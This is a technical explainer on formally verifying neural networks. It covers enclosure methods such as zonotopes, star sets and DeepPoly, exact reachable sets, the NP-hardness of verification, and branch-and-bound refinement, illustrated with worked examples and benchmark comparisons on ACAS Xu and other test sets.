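The verifier needs the bounds l and u for a neuron before it can draw that neuron's triangle, and finding them may take two more linear programs per ReLU. The programs also grow from layer to layer, and in a network with N neurons they can reach N variables and 3N constraints, plus those that describe the inputs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, five inputs and ten limits on those inputs, so the worst case is 600 programs, the last of them with about 300 variables and 900 constraints. That is manageable, but a large image classifier would be much harder to handle this way.

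PyRAT can avoid some of this work by using "constrained zonotopes", which add the two lower sides of the triangle to the zonotope's band and so describe the same region as a star. To bound a neuron, PyRAT attaches a non-negative weight to each constraint and computes a bound from the weights. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust them in small steps to tighten the bound and stop whenever it runs out of time.

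### Backward linear bounds

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. In 2018, Huan Zhang and co-authors had published CROWN, which describes each neuron in essentially the same way. For each neuron, the verifier stores lower and upper numerical bounds, as in interval arithmetic, plus lower and upper bounds that are linear formulas in the neurons that feed it. For an affine layer, the two linear bounds coincide and are exact. For an unstable ReLU, the upper linear bound is the top side of the triangle. The lower one is a line through the origin, αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. Slopes 0 and 1 give the two lower sides of the triangle, and slopes in between give lines that also stay below the ReLU.

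Because each neuron has only one line above it and one below, the verifier can use back-substitution instead of a linear program. Starting from the output, it replaces each neuron with its formula in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs are left. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper formula for neurons with a positive coefficient and the lower formula for those with a negative one.

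In f = p − 2q, p has a positive coefficient and q has a negative one, so

f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5).

The result depends heavily on the slope α chosen for q.

| Slope α | Upper bound on f | Largest value for x in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 + 0.5x | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 − 1.5x | 3 |

All three bounds are sound, but only the one from a slope of 1/4 is tight enough to prove that the output stays below 0.8. The lower bound on f also depends on the slope. With the lower formula for p, slopes of 0 and 1 both give −1, while a slope of 1/2 gives −0.5.

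A common rule uses 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. This gives 0 for q, but the areas are equal for p. Both choices for p give the enclosure [−1, 1], which is no better than the result of interval arithmetic and takes several times as much computation. The rule treats each neuron separately and doesn't take into account the property being proved.

With the best slopes, the method recovers the full precision of the triangles in this example. A slope of 1/4 combines three quarters of the inequality q ≥ 0 with one quarter of q ≥ x − 0.5, so choosing a slope weights the triangle's two lower sides. Shmuel and Katz treat the slope, α, as a parameter to tune. Since every value between 0 and 1 is sound, a program can search for good slopes and stop at any point, as PyRAT does with its weights. The search takes several passes through the network instead of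 one. According to Lemesle and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won the verification competition every year from 2021 to 2024. It builds on these bounds, but it also splits hard problems into parts.

Back-substitution takes the most computation. For a single neuron, the work grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of the widest layer's width. If the verifier bounds every neuron this way, doubling the width multiplies the total work by about eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four. The verifier can save time by stopping the substitution after a few layers and using intervals from there. Better use of hardware also helps. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, the developers' slides for GPUPoly, reports the same precision as DeepPoly at a much higher speed on most networks.

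### Asking the right question of an enclosure

Even with a good enclosure, a verifier can fail to prove that one score is higher than another if it bounds each score separately instead of bounding their difference. Singh and colleagues work through a small classifier with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two output scores, and try to prove that the score o₀ is always higher than o₁. Interval arithmetic puts o₀ in [0.6, 2.3] and o₁ in [−1.3, 1.6], which overlap, so the proof fails. Zonotopes give slightly narrower intervals that still overlap. But if the verifier subtracts one zonotope formula from the other before bounding the result, shared noise symbols partly cancel, and the lower bound on o₀ − o₁ is 0.11, which is enough to prove the property. DeepPoly also proves it, with a lower bound of 0.2.

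In the monograph's example of intervals failing, they fail only because they bound the scores separately. The two hidden ReLUs output y₁ and y₂, and the last layer computes o₀ = y₁ + y₂ + 0.5 and o₁ = 2y₁ − y₂ − 1, so o₀ − o₁ = 1.5 − y₁ + 2y₂. Interval arithmetic already gives y₁ ≤ 1.3 and y₂ ≥ 0, so the difference is at least 0.2. This bound is exact, and better than the zonotope's.

When a property compares two outputs, PyRAT adds a layer to the network to compute their difference, then bounds that difference. The layer takes almost no extra computation, and it removes the false alarms that arise when a tool reduces a classifier's scores to one interval per class.

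### How much the tighter methods prove

Tran and colleagues compared three of these methods on 17 ACAS Xu questions where the property was known to hold. Zonotopes proved it in 5, DeepPoly-style bounds in 6, and approximate stars in 16. Each zonotope run took about a tenth of a second or less, while most runs of the other two methods took about six seconds.

The striking precision figures need careful reading because Tran and colleagues, who developed the star method, also wrote their own versions of the two methods they compared it with. Their version of DeepPoly appears to have solved linear programs to find each neuron's range, so its six-second runtime is a poor measure of how fast back-substitution is. Their version also used fixed slopes, which can lose most of the benefit, as the example above shows.

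They also measured how much every pixel of one handwritten digit could change before each method's proof failed. On a network with five hidden layers and 250 neurons, zonotopes certified a change of 0.0046, DeepPoly-style bounds 0.0051 and stars 0.0055. All three methods certified the same amount on two networks with single hidden layers of 2,000 and 4,000 neurons. The choice of method mattered less in this test than the ACAS Xu results suggest.

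*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures, comparing the approximate stars in the NNV3 verifier with the interval bounds in a commercial library from MathWorks. The times in the table are averages per question.

| Test set | Questions | Refuted in the star run | Proved by intervals | Proved by approximate stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 20 | 3 | 0 (0.06 s) | 10 (0.69 s) |
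| ACAS Xu, property 4 | 20 | 3 | 0 (0.07 s) | 9 (0.90 s) |
| RL (control networks) | 50 | 14 | 20 (0.04 s) | 32 (0.14 s) |
| Collins RUL (convolutional) | 62 | 47 | 10 (0.65 s) | 10 (0.29 s) |
| OVAL21 (convolutional) | 30 | 10 | 0 (0.28 s) | 0 (33.47 s) |

The first row is probably the best single piece of evidence for the cheap enclosure. Approximate stars settled 13 of the 20 questions in under a second each, while NNV3's exact method, with 15 minutes for each question, proved only eight and ran out of time on nine. (The three refutations presumably concern the three networks that Reluplex left out when it proved this property on the other 42.)

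The last row is the best evidence against this case. Approximate stars proved none of the OVAL21 questions and timed out on six, so the method was both slow and ineffective on those networks. On Collins RUL, stars gained nothing over plain intervals. Tumlin and colleagues also tried a faster, looser variant of the star method, which proved as many properties as the standard variant on the control networks but only one instead of ten on ACAS Xu property 3.

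In another of their comparisons, on a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers, both NNV3's looser stars and the MathWorks library's version of DeepPoly proved robustness in all 25 cases at every perturbation size. DeepPoly took about 10 seconds at each size, while the stars took 6 seconds for the smallest perturbation and 35 for one eight times as large. A larger input set makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron enlarges the star's linear programs, whereas DeepPoly's back-substitution takes about the same amount of computation regardless of the set's size.

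### Beyond small ReLU networks

Verifiers also have sound rules for operations other than ReLUs. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, PyRAT draws a line between the ends of the curve over the neuron's input range, then widens it into a band that just contains the curve. Since the curve is never straight, every sigmoid neuron adds a noise symbol, including those that would add none in a ReLU network. For rounding to the nearest integer, PyRAT keeps the unrounded number and adds a noise term of up to 0.5 in either direction.

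Some operations can be rewritten using ones that already have a rule. For example, image networks often use a layer that keeps only the largest of several values, and PyRAT rewrites this layer with the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

The input set X can also have a complicated shape. This happens when X contains every version of an image rotated or rescaled within some range, because each pixel of a transformed image blends several pixels of the original. Verifiers usually enclose X in a box by computing an interval for each pixel, then pass the box through the network with any of the methods above. The proof stays sound because the box contains all of X. Singh, Gehr and colleagues combined DeepPoly with splitting to prove robustness to rotation, which they report as the first such proof for rotations that blend neighbouring pixels.

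NNV3 covers an unusually wide range of architectures. Besides ordinary and convolutional networks, it handles recurrent networks, networks defined by differential equations, networks that label every pixel of an image, and graph networks, whose inputs describe objects and the connections between them. Most of its sets are versions of the star, with pixels, video frames or graph nodes in place of single numbers. The demonstrations in Tumlin and colleagues are modest in size:

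- For a classifier of four-frame videos of handwritten digits, NNV3 proved robustness for 7 of 10 videos in an average of about 36 seconds each. The other three were "unknown".
- For graph networks that predict voltages in a model power grid with 24 nodes, it enclosed the predictions of three different designs when the power values at the nodes could vary.
- For a digit classifier with five hidden layers and 2,304 neurons, it let the weights of one layer vary, instead of the input, by as much as rounding them to 8 bits might change them. It certified the classification of 69 out of 100 images. An earlier method certified 13.

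Other tools have handled larger networks or inputs. In 2018, DeepZ verified 97% of its cases on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, taking 133 seconds on average. Singh and colleagues cite verifiers that have handled up to a million neurons or more than 100 layers. PyRAT has given guarantees for classifiers of 224 × 224-pixel colour images (about 150,000 inputs), though Lemesle and colleagues give no running times. Size alone predicts success poorly, because the same method may prove a property of a large network and fail on a smaller one. Much depends on how developers trained the network and how large an input set they want to cover.

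On sufficiently hard problems, weaker guarantees replace sound enclosures. For TinyYOLO, an object-detection network, NNV3 uses a mode that builds a set from sampled inputs, which took about two minutes for each of three properties. With 99.9% confidence, the set contains the outputs of at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. It may miss some outputs, so it isn't an enclosure in the sense used here.

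Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are also difficult to enclose because they multiply values that all vary with the input, and the rules for weighted sums do not apply to such products. Researchers have designed zonotopes with special rules for these operations, but NNV3 does not yet handle them, and PyRAT's developers list tighter enclosures for transformers as future work.

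### Living with "unknown"

Verifiers based on enclosures can reduce the number of undecided cases with little extra computation by searching for counterexamples first, as SuperSimple does. PyRAT tries both random inputs and inputs designed to break the property, and if any of them breaks it, PyRAT doesn't need to compute an enclosure.

Undecided regions are harmless if the designers have a fallback. Lemesle and colleagues describe a project with Airbus on ACAS Xu networks that use 8-bit integers. PyRAT checks the network's advice against the original lookup table over regions of the input space. The system uses the network in regions where PyRAT can validate it and the table everywhere else, including regions where the enclosure is merely too loose. An "unknown" result reduces the memory saved by using the network, but the aircraft still gets the table's advice.

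## The case for the exact reachable set

In the Airbus project, an exact reachable set would let the aircraft use the network in regions that are excluded only because PyRAT's enclosure is too loose. If a verifier computes the exact reachable set R, it can determine whether R lies inside S, and Xiang and colleagues point out that either answer is sound.

An exact set also contains every unsafe output, and the verifier can trace each one back to the inputs that cause it. Engineers then know the full extent of a fault instead of a single example. Tran and colleagues suggest using those inputs to retrain the network. The verifier can also reuse the set to decide any number of properties that share an input set X. Comparing an enclosure with the exact set shows how loose the enclosure is, which is hard to judge otherwise.

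### One linear piece for each activation pattern

An activation pattern lists which ReLUs pass their input on and which return zero. The network is linear on the region where a given pattern holds. Each ReLU contributes one linear inequality to that region (its input is either at least zero or at most zero), so the region is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides. A linear function maps a polyhedron to another polyhedron, and R is the union of these output polyhedra over all patterns.

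The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) has four conceivable patterns.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | f(x) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 only |
| on | off | [0, 0.5] | x | [0, 0.5] |
| on | on | [0.5, 1] | 1 − x | [0, 0.5] |
| off | on | none | | |

The last pattern is impossible because it would need an input that is at most 0 and at least 0.5. The union of the results from the other three patterns is [0, 0.5], which is R.

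This proves the network safe under the limit of 0.6, which the enclosure [−0.5, 0.75] could not do. Under the limit of 0.4, the pieces also give all the counterexamples. The output is x on the second piece, which exceeds 0.4 for inputs above 0.4, and 1 − x on the third, which exceeds 0.4 for inputs below 0.6. The network therefore breaks the limit on exactly the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the gap that the eleven tests missed.

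### Splitting star sets

Xiang and colleagues compute R one layer at a time. For a layer of n neurons, their method considers all 2ⁿ patterns for every polyhedron that arrives from the previous layer. (For patterns that mix the two modes, their formula leaves the negative numbers unchanged instead of replacing them with zero, but their drawing of the same case is correct.)

Tran and colleagues do the same job with star sets, which are cheaper to pass through a layer's weights. Where the approximate method keeps a single star and adds a triangle for each unstable ReLU, the exact method splits the star:

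1. Pass the star through the layer's weights and biases, as in the approximate method.
2. Use linear programs to find the range of each neuron's input.
3. If a neuron's input is never negative, leave the star alone. If it is never positive, set that coordinate to zero.
4. If the neuron is unstable, cut the star in two. One part gets the constraint that the neuron's input is at least zero and is otherwise unchanged. The other gets the opposite constraint, and the algorithm sets that coordinate to zero.

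Suppose the inputs to a layer's two neurons fill the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. Cutting on the first neuron leaves the right half unchanged and flattens the left half onto the vertical axis. Cutting both parts on the second neuron produces four pieces: the smaller square from 0 to 1, two of its edges and one corner. The smaller square already contains the edges and the corner, but the algorithm still has to carry them into the next layer because they come from different inputs.

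The constraints always apply to the same variables that described X. To find the counterexamples, the verifier intersects each final star with the unsafe set U and uses the remaining constraints to select inputs from X. Tran and colleagues demonstrated this on an ACAS Xu network, using a property that the network violates. The reachable set consisted of 421 stars, 60 of which extended into U. Once the reachable set was available, constructing the complete set of counterexamples took about one second.

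### How many pieces to expect

Each unstable neuron can double the number of stars, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ. For the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, that upper limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, compared with the 421 stars in the demonstration.

The number of pieces is usually much smaller than the worst case because the neurons divide the same input set, and most combinations of their modes can't occur for any input. With one input and one hidden layer, each neuron switches at no more than one point, so ten neurons can cut the input range into at most 11 pieces, even though their modes have 1,024 possible combinations.

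Adding layers can bring the exponential growth back. Doubling the output of the two-neuron network gives a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives a function that rises and falls twice, and each further copy doubles the number of linear pieces. Only one neuron in each copy is unstable, since the other never receives a negative input. Ten copies therefore have ten unstable neurons and 1,024 pieces, which is the worst case, even though the reachable set is just the interval [0, 1].

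*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes the set more compactly with hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with extra variables that can take only two values. Each setting of those variables selects one piece, so the description grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs. But checking whether the set overlaps U still requires searching through the settings. The paper also offers a variant that takes less computation, using triangles for the ReLUs where they are expected to loosen the result least.

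### Why verification is hard in general

The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues concerns a simpler task than computing R, which is to decide whether the network can produce any unsafe output at all. Their proof, sketched in the first section, turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) illustrates the construction with this formula:

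(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. It computes "not" as 1 − x and "or" as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), then adds the values of the three clauses. The unsafe set contains only the output 3. If X₁ is 1 and the other variables are 0, every clause equals 1, so (1, 0, 0, 0) is both a counterexample and a solution of the formula.

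The inputs can also be fractions, however. If every variable is 0.5, each clause equals 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1 whatever the formula is, so the network would appear to solve formulas that have no solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But an input of 0.5 makes both terms zero, so it passes the check.

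Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original proof, so the theorem stands. The lecture notes use the check ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. If the definition of "unsafe" also requires this value to be zero for every input, fractional inputs no longer count as unsafe.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly. The original argument overlooked that a counterexample might take too many digits to write down. Their version checks a proposed activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find a counterexample or show that the pattern has none. The hard part is therefore finding the right pattern. It also follows that if the number of ReLUs is bounded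 by a constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

The problem remains NP-hard under some other restrictions on the network. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove it for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. There is a fast algorithm for one neuron per layer, and the cases of two and three are open.

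To fit a whole 3-SAT assignment into one input, Bournez and colleagues write it as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The solution (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes 0.1333 in base 4, or about 0.496 in decimal. Successive layers read the digits one by one. Using only 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the codes, which are necessary because the network's output is continuous. Some neurons compute an error that is zero only close to a valid code, so other inputs can't pass as solutions.

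NP-completeness is a worst-case result for ReLU networks as a class, so a particular network may be easier to verify. Networks that encode logical formulas are hard by design, but a trained network may have only a few hundred pieces. Katz and colleagues found that their search could often ignore many of the ReLUs. A verifier also does not have to compute R to be complete. Branch and bound, the subject of the next section, divides the problem only as far as needed to answer a particular question.

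The theorem also limits enclosures. Unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm, which most researchers doubt, any fast and sound verifier must return "unknown" for some safe networks. Bournez and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate a network's smallest output to within a certain constant error, so a fast method can't promise a tight enclosure for every network either. (Counting a network's unsafe inputs is thought to be harder still.)

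### What overapproximation saves, and what it loses

Tran and colleagues also ran three exact methods on the 17 ACAS Xu questions from the previous section: their star method, an older method based on polyhedra, and Reluplex. The figures below are from 2019.

| Method | Processor cores | Proved, out of 17 | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 90 | 17 | 33 s | 1,481 s |
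| Exact polyhedra | 90 | 10 | 1,664 s | over 1 hour |
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 585 s | 5,986 s |
| Approximate stars | 1 | 16 | 5.8 s | 14 s |
| DeepPoly-style bounds | 1 | 6 | 5.9 s | 6.4 s |
| Zonotopes | 1 | 5 | 0.07 s | 0.10 s |

Tran and colleagues report that exact stars were about 19 times faster than Reluplex on average, but they ran exact stars on 90 cores and Reluplex on one. They also timed the proof of one property with different numbers of cores. On a single core, exact stars took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653, while approximate stars took 7.5 seconds and zonotopes took 0.1. Overapproximation was therefore about 100 times faster than exact stars when it used approximate stars, and nearly 8,000 times faster when it used zonotopes.

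Exact stars completed all 17 proofs in about 33 minutes. Zonotopes were faster but failed to complete 12 of them. Approximate stars were also faster and failed on only one, which exact stars proved in 77 seconds. Running approximate stars on all 17 and exact stars on the remaining one would have taken about three minutes.

Looseness also reduces the size of the disturbance a method can certify. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers and 140 neurons, the exact method certified that every pixel of one image could change by 0.0036 without changing the answer. Approximate stars certified 0.00269, about three quarters of that, and zonotopes certified 0.00248. The exact method exceeded its one-hour limit on each of the four larger classifiers, the smallest of which had 250 neurons.

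The newest like-for-like comparison is in NNV3. Tumlin and colleagues ran exact and approximate stars on the same machine, with a limit of 15 minutes per question. In the table below, "settled" means proved or refuted.

| Test set | Questions | Settled by exact stars | Exact runs out of time | Settled by approximate stars | Left "unknown" by approximate stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 7 |
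| ACAS Xu, property 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| RL (control networks) | 50 | 47 | 2 | 46 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 70 | 19 | 71 | 19 |

(The exact method also returned "unknown" once on the control networks, which is odd because an exact computation that finishes should leave nothing undecided.)

The two methods settled almost the same number of questions, but the exact method took far longer. Approximate stars needed about 39 seconds for all 90 questions. The exact method's average times, between 5 and 84 seconds, are too low to include the runs that hit the 15-minute limit. Adding 15 minutes for each of those runs brings its total to roughly five hours. On property 3, approximate stars found at least two proofs that the exact method missed.

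These results considerably weaken the practical case for exact sets. An exact method can decide every question in principle, but it leaves some undecided when time runs out, and a timeout is no more useful to an engineer than an "unknown". The exact method did find one more counterexample on the control networks, and it remains the better choice for finding the complete set of unsafe inputs for a small network.

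The exact method also works on fewer kinds of network. Star sets are exact only for piecewise linear layers, such as ReLU and convolutional layers, so they are not exact for sigmoid layers. Even for piecewise linear networks, Wang and colleagues describe the exact method as often infeasible when there are many inputs or the network is very large.

### Propagating only the boundary

Another way to reduce computation, for some networks, is to analyse only the boundary of the input set X. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) does this for networks that are homeomorphisms on X, meaning that they are continuous, never map two inputs to the same output, and have a continuous inverse. Such a network maps the boundary of X to the boundary of the reachable set R, and the interior to the interior. If the boundary of R lies in a safe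 set without holes, the rest of R does too.

The two-neuron network shows why the condition matters. The boundary of [−1, 1] is the points −1 and 1, and the output is 0 at both. Checking only these points would wrongly certify the limit of 0.4, because the output reaches 0.5 between them. The method doesn't apply here because many inputs produce the same output.

It requires the following:

- The network has as many outputs as inputs and is a homeomorphism on X.
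- X is closed and bounded.
- S is simply connected, meaning that any loop in S can shrink to a point without leaving S.

The last condition is too weak in three or more dimensions. A three-dimensional hollow ball is simply connected, because a loop can slide around the cavity. If the safe set were such a ball, the boundary of R could lie in the shell while the interior of R filled the unsafe cavity. This doesn't affect the published experiments, whose safe sets are boxes.

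Some architectures are homeomorphisms by design, including neural ODEs, which compute their output by solving a differential equation. For other networks, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to check that the Jacobian (the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the inputs) has a nonzero determinant everywhere on X. This test requires a differentiable network, so it excludes ReLU networks.

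A non-zero determinant shows only that the network is invertible near each point, so two distant inputs could still share an output. But it also makes the network an open map on the interior of X, meaning that small changes to an interior input can move the output in every direction. This is enough for the argument, because an interior point then can't land on the boundary of R. Liang and colleagues explicitly adopt this weaker condition in their 2023 extension of the method.

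In the experiments, analysing the boundary was faster than analysing the whole input set because it required fewer pieces. For a sigmoid network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the boundary analysis proved safety with 20 pieces in 0.06 seconds, while the whole-set analysis needed 64 pieces and 0.74 seconds. For a neural ODE with two inputs, analysing the boundary took 221 seconds and analysing the whole set took 671. Both analyses used enclosures, so the method as published returns only "safe" or "unknown". With an exact method on the boundary, it could decide every case, but it would not list the counterexamples inside X.

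If the network is a homeomorphism only on some part of the interior of X, the verifier can skip that part and analyse the rest. Liang and colleagues skipped 56% of the input set of one such network, which reduced the computation time only slightly, from 0.052 seconds for the whole set to 0.046 seconds.

The gain also shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Cutting each side of a box with d inputs into k slices gives kᵈ small boxes, while the boundary has about 2d·kᵈ⁻¹ pieces, so analysing only the boundary reduces the number of pieces by a factor of about k/(2d). With two inputs and 100 slices per side, the boundary has 400 pieces and the whole box has 10,000. With five inputs and ten slices per side, both have 100,000. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, analysing the boundary would need fewer pieces only if the verifier cut every side into more than 1,568 slices.

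## The case for refining only where the cheap test fails

On the 17 ACAS Xu questions in the previous section, running approximate stars first, and the exact method only where they failed, would have saved most of the computing time. Most leading verifiers do the same within a single question. They compute a quick enclosure first, and if it fails to prove the property, they do more work on the part of the problem it left undecided.

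Selective refinement works because an enclosure is rarely loose everywhere. In the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with a limit of 0.6, interval arithmetic immediately proves that every input below 0 is safe. The only difficult inputs are just above x = 0.5, where the output peaks.

### Searching for a counterexample

Many tools look for a counterexample before they try to prove safety. If the limit is 0.4, the input 0.5 is a counterexample, so the tool doesn't need to compute an enclosure.

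The simplest search tries random inputs. The unsafe inputs, between 0.4 and 0.6, make up a tenth of X, so 50 random inputs would miss them all only about 0.5% of the time. Random search gets much weaker as the number of input dimensions grows. If the unsafe inputs covered a tenth of the range in each of five dimensions, they would fill one part in 100,000 of X, and 1,000 random inputs would include one only about 1% of the time.

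A gradient search uses the network's slope to choose the next input to test. In the usual version, projected gradient descent, the program changes the input by a small step in the direction that moves the output towards the unsafe set, and returns to X if the step has left it. Starting from 0.2 with steps of 0.1, it reaches 0.5 in three steps. Starting from −0.5, it does not move because the network is flat there, so tools use many starting points.

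A search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose the output limit is 0.49 and the network exceeds it for inputs between 0.49 and 0.51. Starting from 0.23 with steps of 0.1, the search climbs to 0.43, overshoots to 0.53, and then alternates between these two inputs forever. Their outputs are 0.43 and 0.47, both safe. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, add that a failed search also doesn't show where the enclosure is loose, since it returns only an input with a safe output.

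The 2026 verification competition included a test set, SoundnessBench, with counterexamples that its designers had hidden from gradient searches. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple, which relies on such a search, found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the test set, which may have helped its tool, but Vibecheck comes from a different team.

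### Splitting the problem

If the search fails and the enclosure is too loose, the verifier can divide X into parts and enclose the outputs for each part separately. Every input in X belongs to at least one part, so if the network is safe on every part, it is safe on X.

With a limit of 0.6, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75 on the whole of X, which decides nothing. Now split X at x = 0. On [−1, 0], both neurons are off and the output is 0. On [0, 1], the first neuron is always on, so it no longer needs a triangle, and

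f(x) ≤ x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5),

which is never more than 0.5. One split has proved the property, and the bound is exact.

Interval arithmetic needs more splits. On a piece [0.5, 0.5 + w], the first neuron is at most 0.5 + w and the second is at least 0, so the upper bound is 0.5 + w. No piece of width w elsewhere in X has a higher bound. Cutting X into 20 pieces of width 0.1 therefore proves the limit of 0.6. A verifier that halves only the undecided pieces needs fewer:

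| Piece | Upper bound from intervals | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1 | split |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | safe |
| [0, 1] | 1 | split |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | safe |
| [0.5, 1] | 1 | split |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.75 | split |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.5 | safe |
| [0.5, 0.625] | 0.625 | split |
| [0.625, 0.75] | 0.5 | safe |
| [0.5, 0.5625] | 0.5625 | safe |
| [0.5625, 0.625] | 0.5 | safe |

The proof takes 11 bound calculations and ends with six pieces, the smallest near the peak. The triangle relaxation took three calculations, but each required more computation. Verifier designers constantly face this trade-off, since tighter bounds mean fewer pieces but more work on each.

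### Branch and bound

The general procedure is called branch and bound. "Branching" is the splitting, and "bounding" is the computation of an enclosure for each part. A typical version works like this:

1. Put the whole problem on a list.
2. If the list is empty, return "safe". Otherwise, take a subproblem from it.
3. Enclose the outputs of that subproblem. If they are all safe, discard it and go back to step 2.
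4. Otherwise, run the network on an input that might be a counterexample. If the output is unsafe, return "unsafe" and the input.
5. Otherwise, split the subproblem in two, add both parts to the list, and go back to step 2.

The verifier also stops and returns "unknown" when it runs out of time, but the work done so far may still be useful. If the interval calculation above had stopped after seven bounds, it would have proved safety everywhere except on [0.5, 0.75], an eighth of X. In the Airbus project described earlier, the aircraft could then use the lookup table for that region only.

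### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

The verifier can split the range of an input, as in the table, or split an unstable neuron into its two linear modes, as the exact method does. In the two-neuron network, cutting X at x = 0 does both, because the first neuron switches modes there.

Input splitting works with any activation function whose enclosure tightens as the pieces shrink. It eventually reaches a proof if the true outputs stay within the limit by some margin, however small. Without a margin, it may never finish. If the limit is exactly 0.5, the network is safe, but interval arithmetic gives the piece that starts at 0.5 a bound of 0.5 + w, which is too high for every positive w, so the verifier would keep halving that piece forever.

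The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, or about 10²³⁶. Li and colleagues therefore split neurons in their image experiments and split inputs only for problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. PyRAT takes a similar approach, while CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and neurons at once.

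Neuron splitting always finishes on a ReLU network, because the number of activation patterns is finite and a linear program can decide each one. In the worst case the verifier does as much work as the exact method, but it can stop early on every branch where an enclosure is enough. α,β-CROWN can also split sigmoids and other curved functions, but splitting is not guaranteed to finish on them, because each piece is still curved.

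There is a catch, which is that the bounds have to respect the splits. Take the branch of the two-neuron network where the first neuron is on and the second is off, so that f(x) = x. If the verifier forgets that the second neuron is off only when x ≤ 0.5, it bounds the output by 1 and can't prove the limit of 0.6, even though there are no neurons left to split. α,β-CROWN avoids this by adding each restriction to the bound with a non-negative weight β, which it can adjust:

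f(x) ≤ x + β(0.5 − x).

The added term is never negative on this branch, so the bound is valid for every choice of β. With β = 1, the bound equals 0.5, which proves the property.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a version of branch and bound that returns "false" if the bound still fails once every neuron has been fixed. That rule is correct only if the bounds are exact at that point. If the bounds ignored the restrictions, the rule would classify the two-neuron network as unsafe.

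The competition offers a rough comparison of splitting with tighter bounds. Agate, an early version of a new tool, combined interval arithmetic with input splitting, while SuperSimple used much tighter linear bounds without splitting. Of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, Agate proved 85 and SuperSimple 54. On safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, Agate proved 162 of 418 properties and SuperSimple 161. On a malware classifier with about 4,000 inputs, Agate proved none of 121 and SuperSimple 120. The results fit the theory well, though Agate also proved nothing on some sets with few inputs, perhaps because it was unfinished.

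### Letting a spurious violation choose the split

A good choice of split can make thousands of others unnecessary. One way to choose is to find out why the last enclosure failed. This approach is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and Pulina and Tacchella used it in their 2010 robot-arm study. The verifier finds the input that seems to cause the violation and runs the real network on it. If the output is safe, the verifier refines the part of the approximation that produced the false alarm.

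In the two-neuron network, the triangle relaxation reaches its highest value at x = 0.5. If the limit is 0.4, this point is a true counterexample. If the limit is 0.6, the violation is spurious, and the verifier compares each triangle with its neuron at x = 0.5. All of the error comes from the first neuron's triangle, and splitting that neuron proves the property.

Li and colleagues add a method of this kind to α,β-CROWN. It scores each unstable neuron by multiplying the neuron's influence on the bound by the size of its error at the suspect input, then splits the neuron with the highest score. In their example, two neurons have equal influence, but the first has inputs from −2 to 18 and the second from −4 to 4. If the suspect input gives them the values 8 and 0, their upper lines are too high by 1 and 2 respectively, so the second is the better choice, although a rule that splits the widest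 range would split the first.

The score counts only errors in the upper line of a neuron's relaxation. α,β-CROWN can already adjust the slope of the lower line, but the upper line is fixed by the ends of the neuron's range, so only a split can tighten it. On one image network, ignoring the lower errors reduced the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 among the questions that both versions solved.

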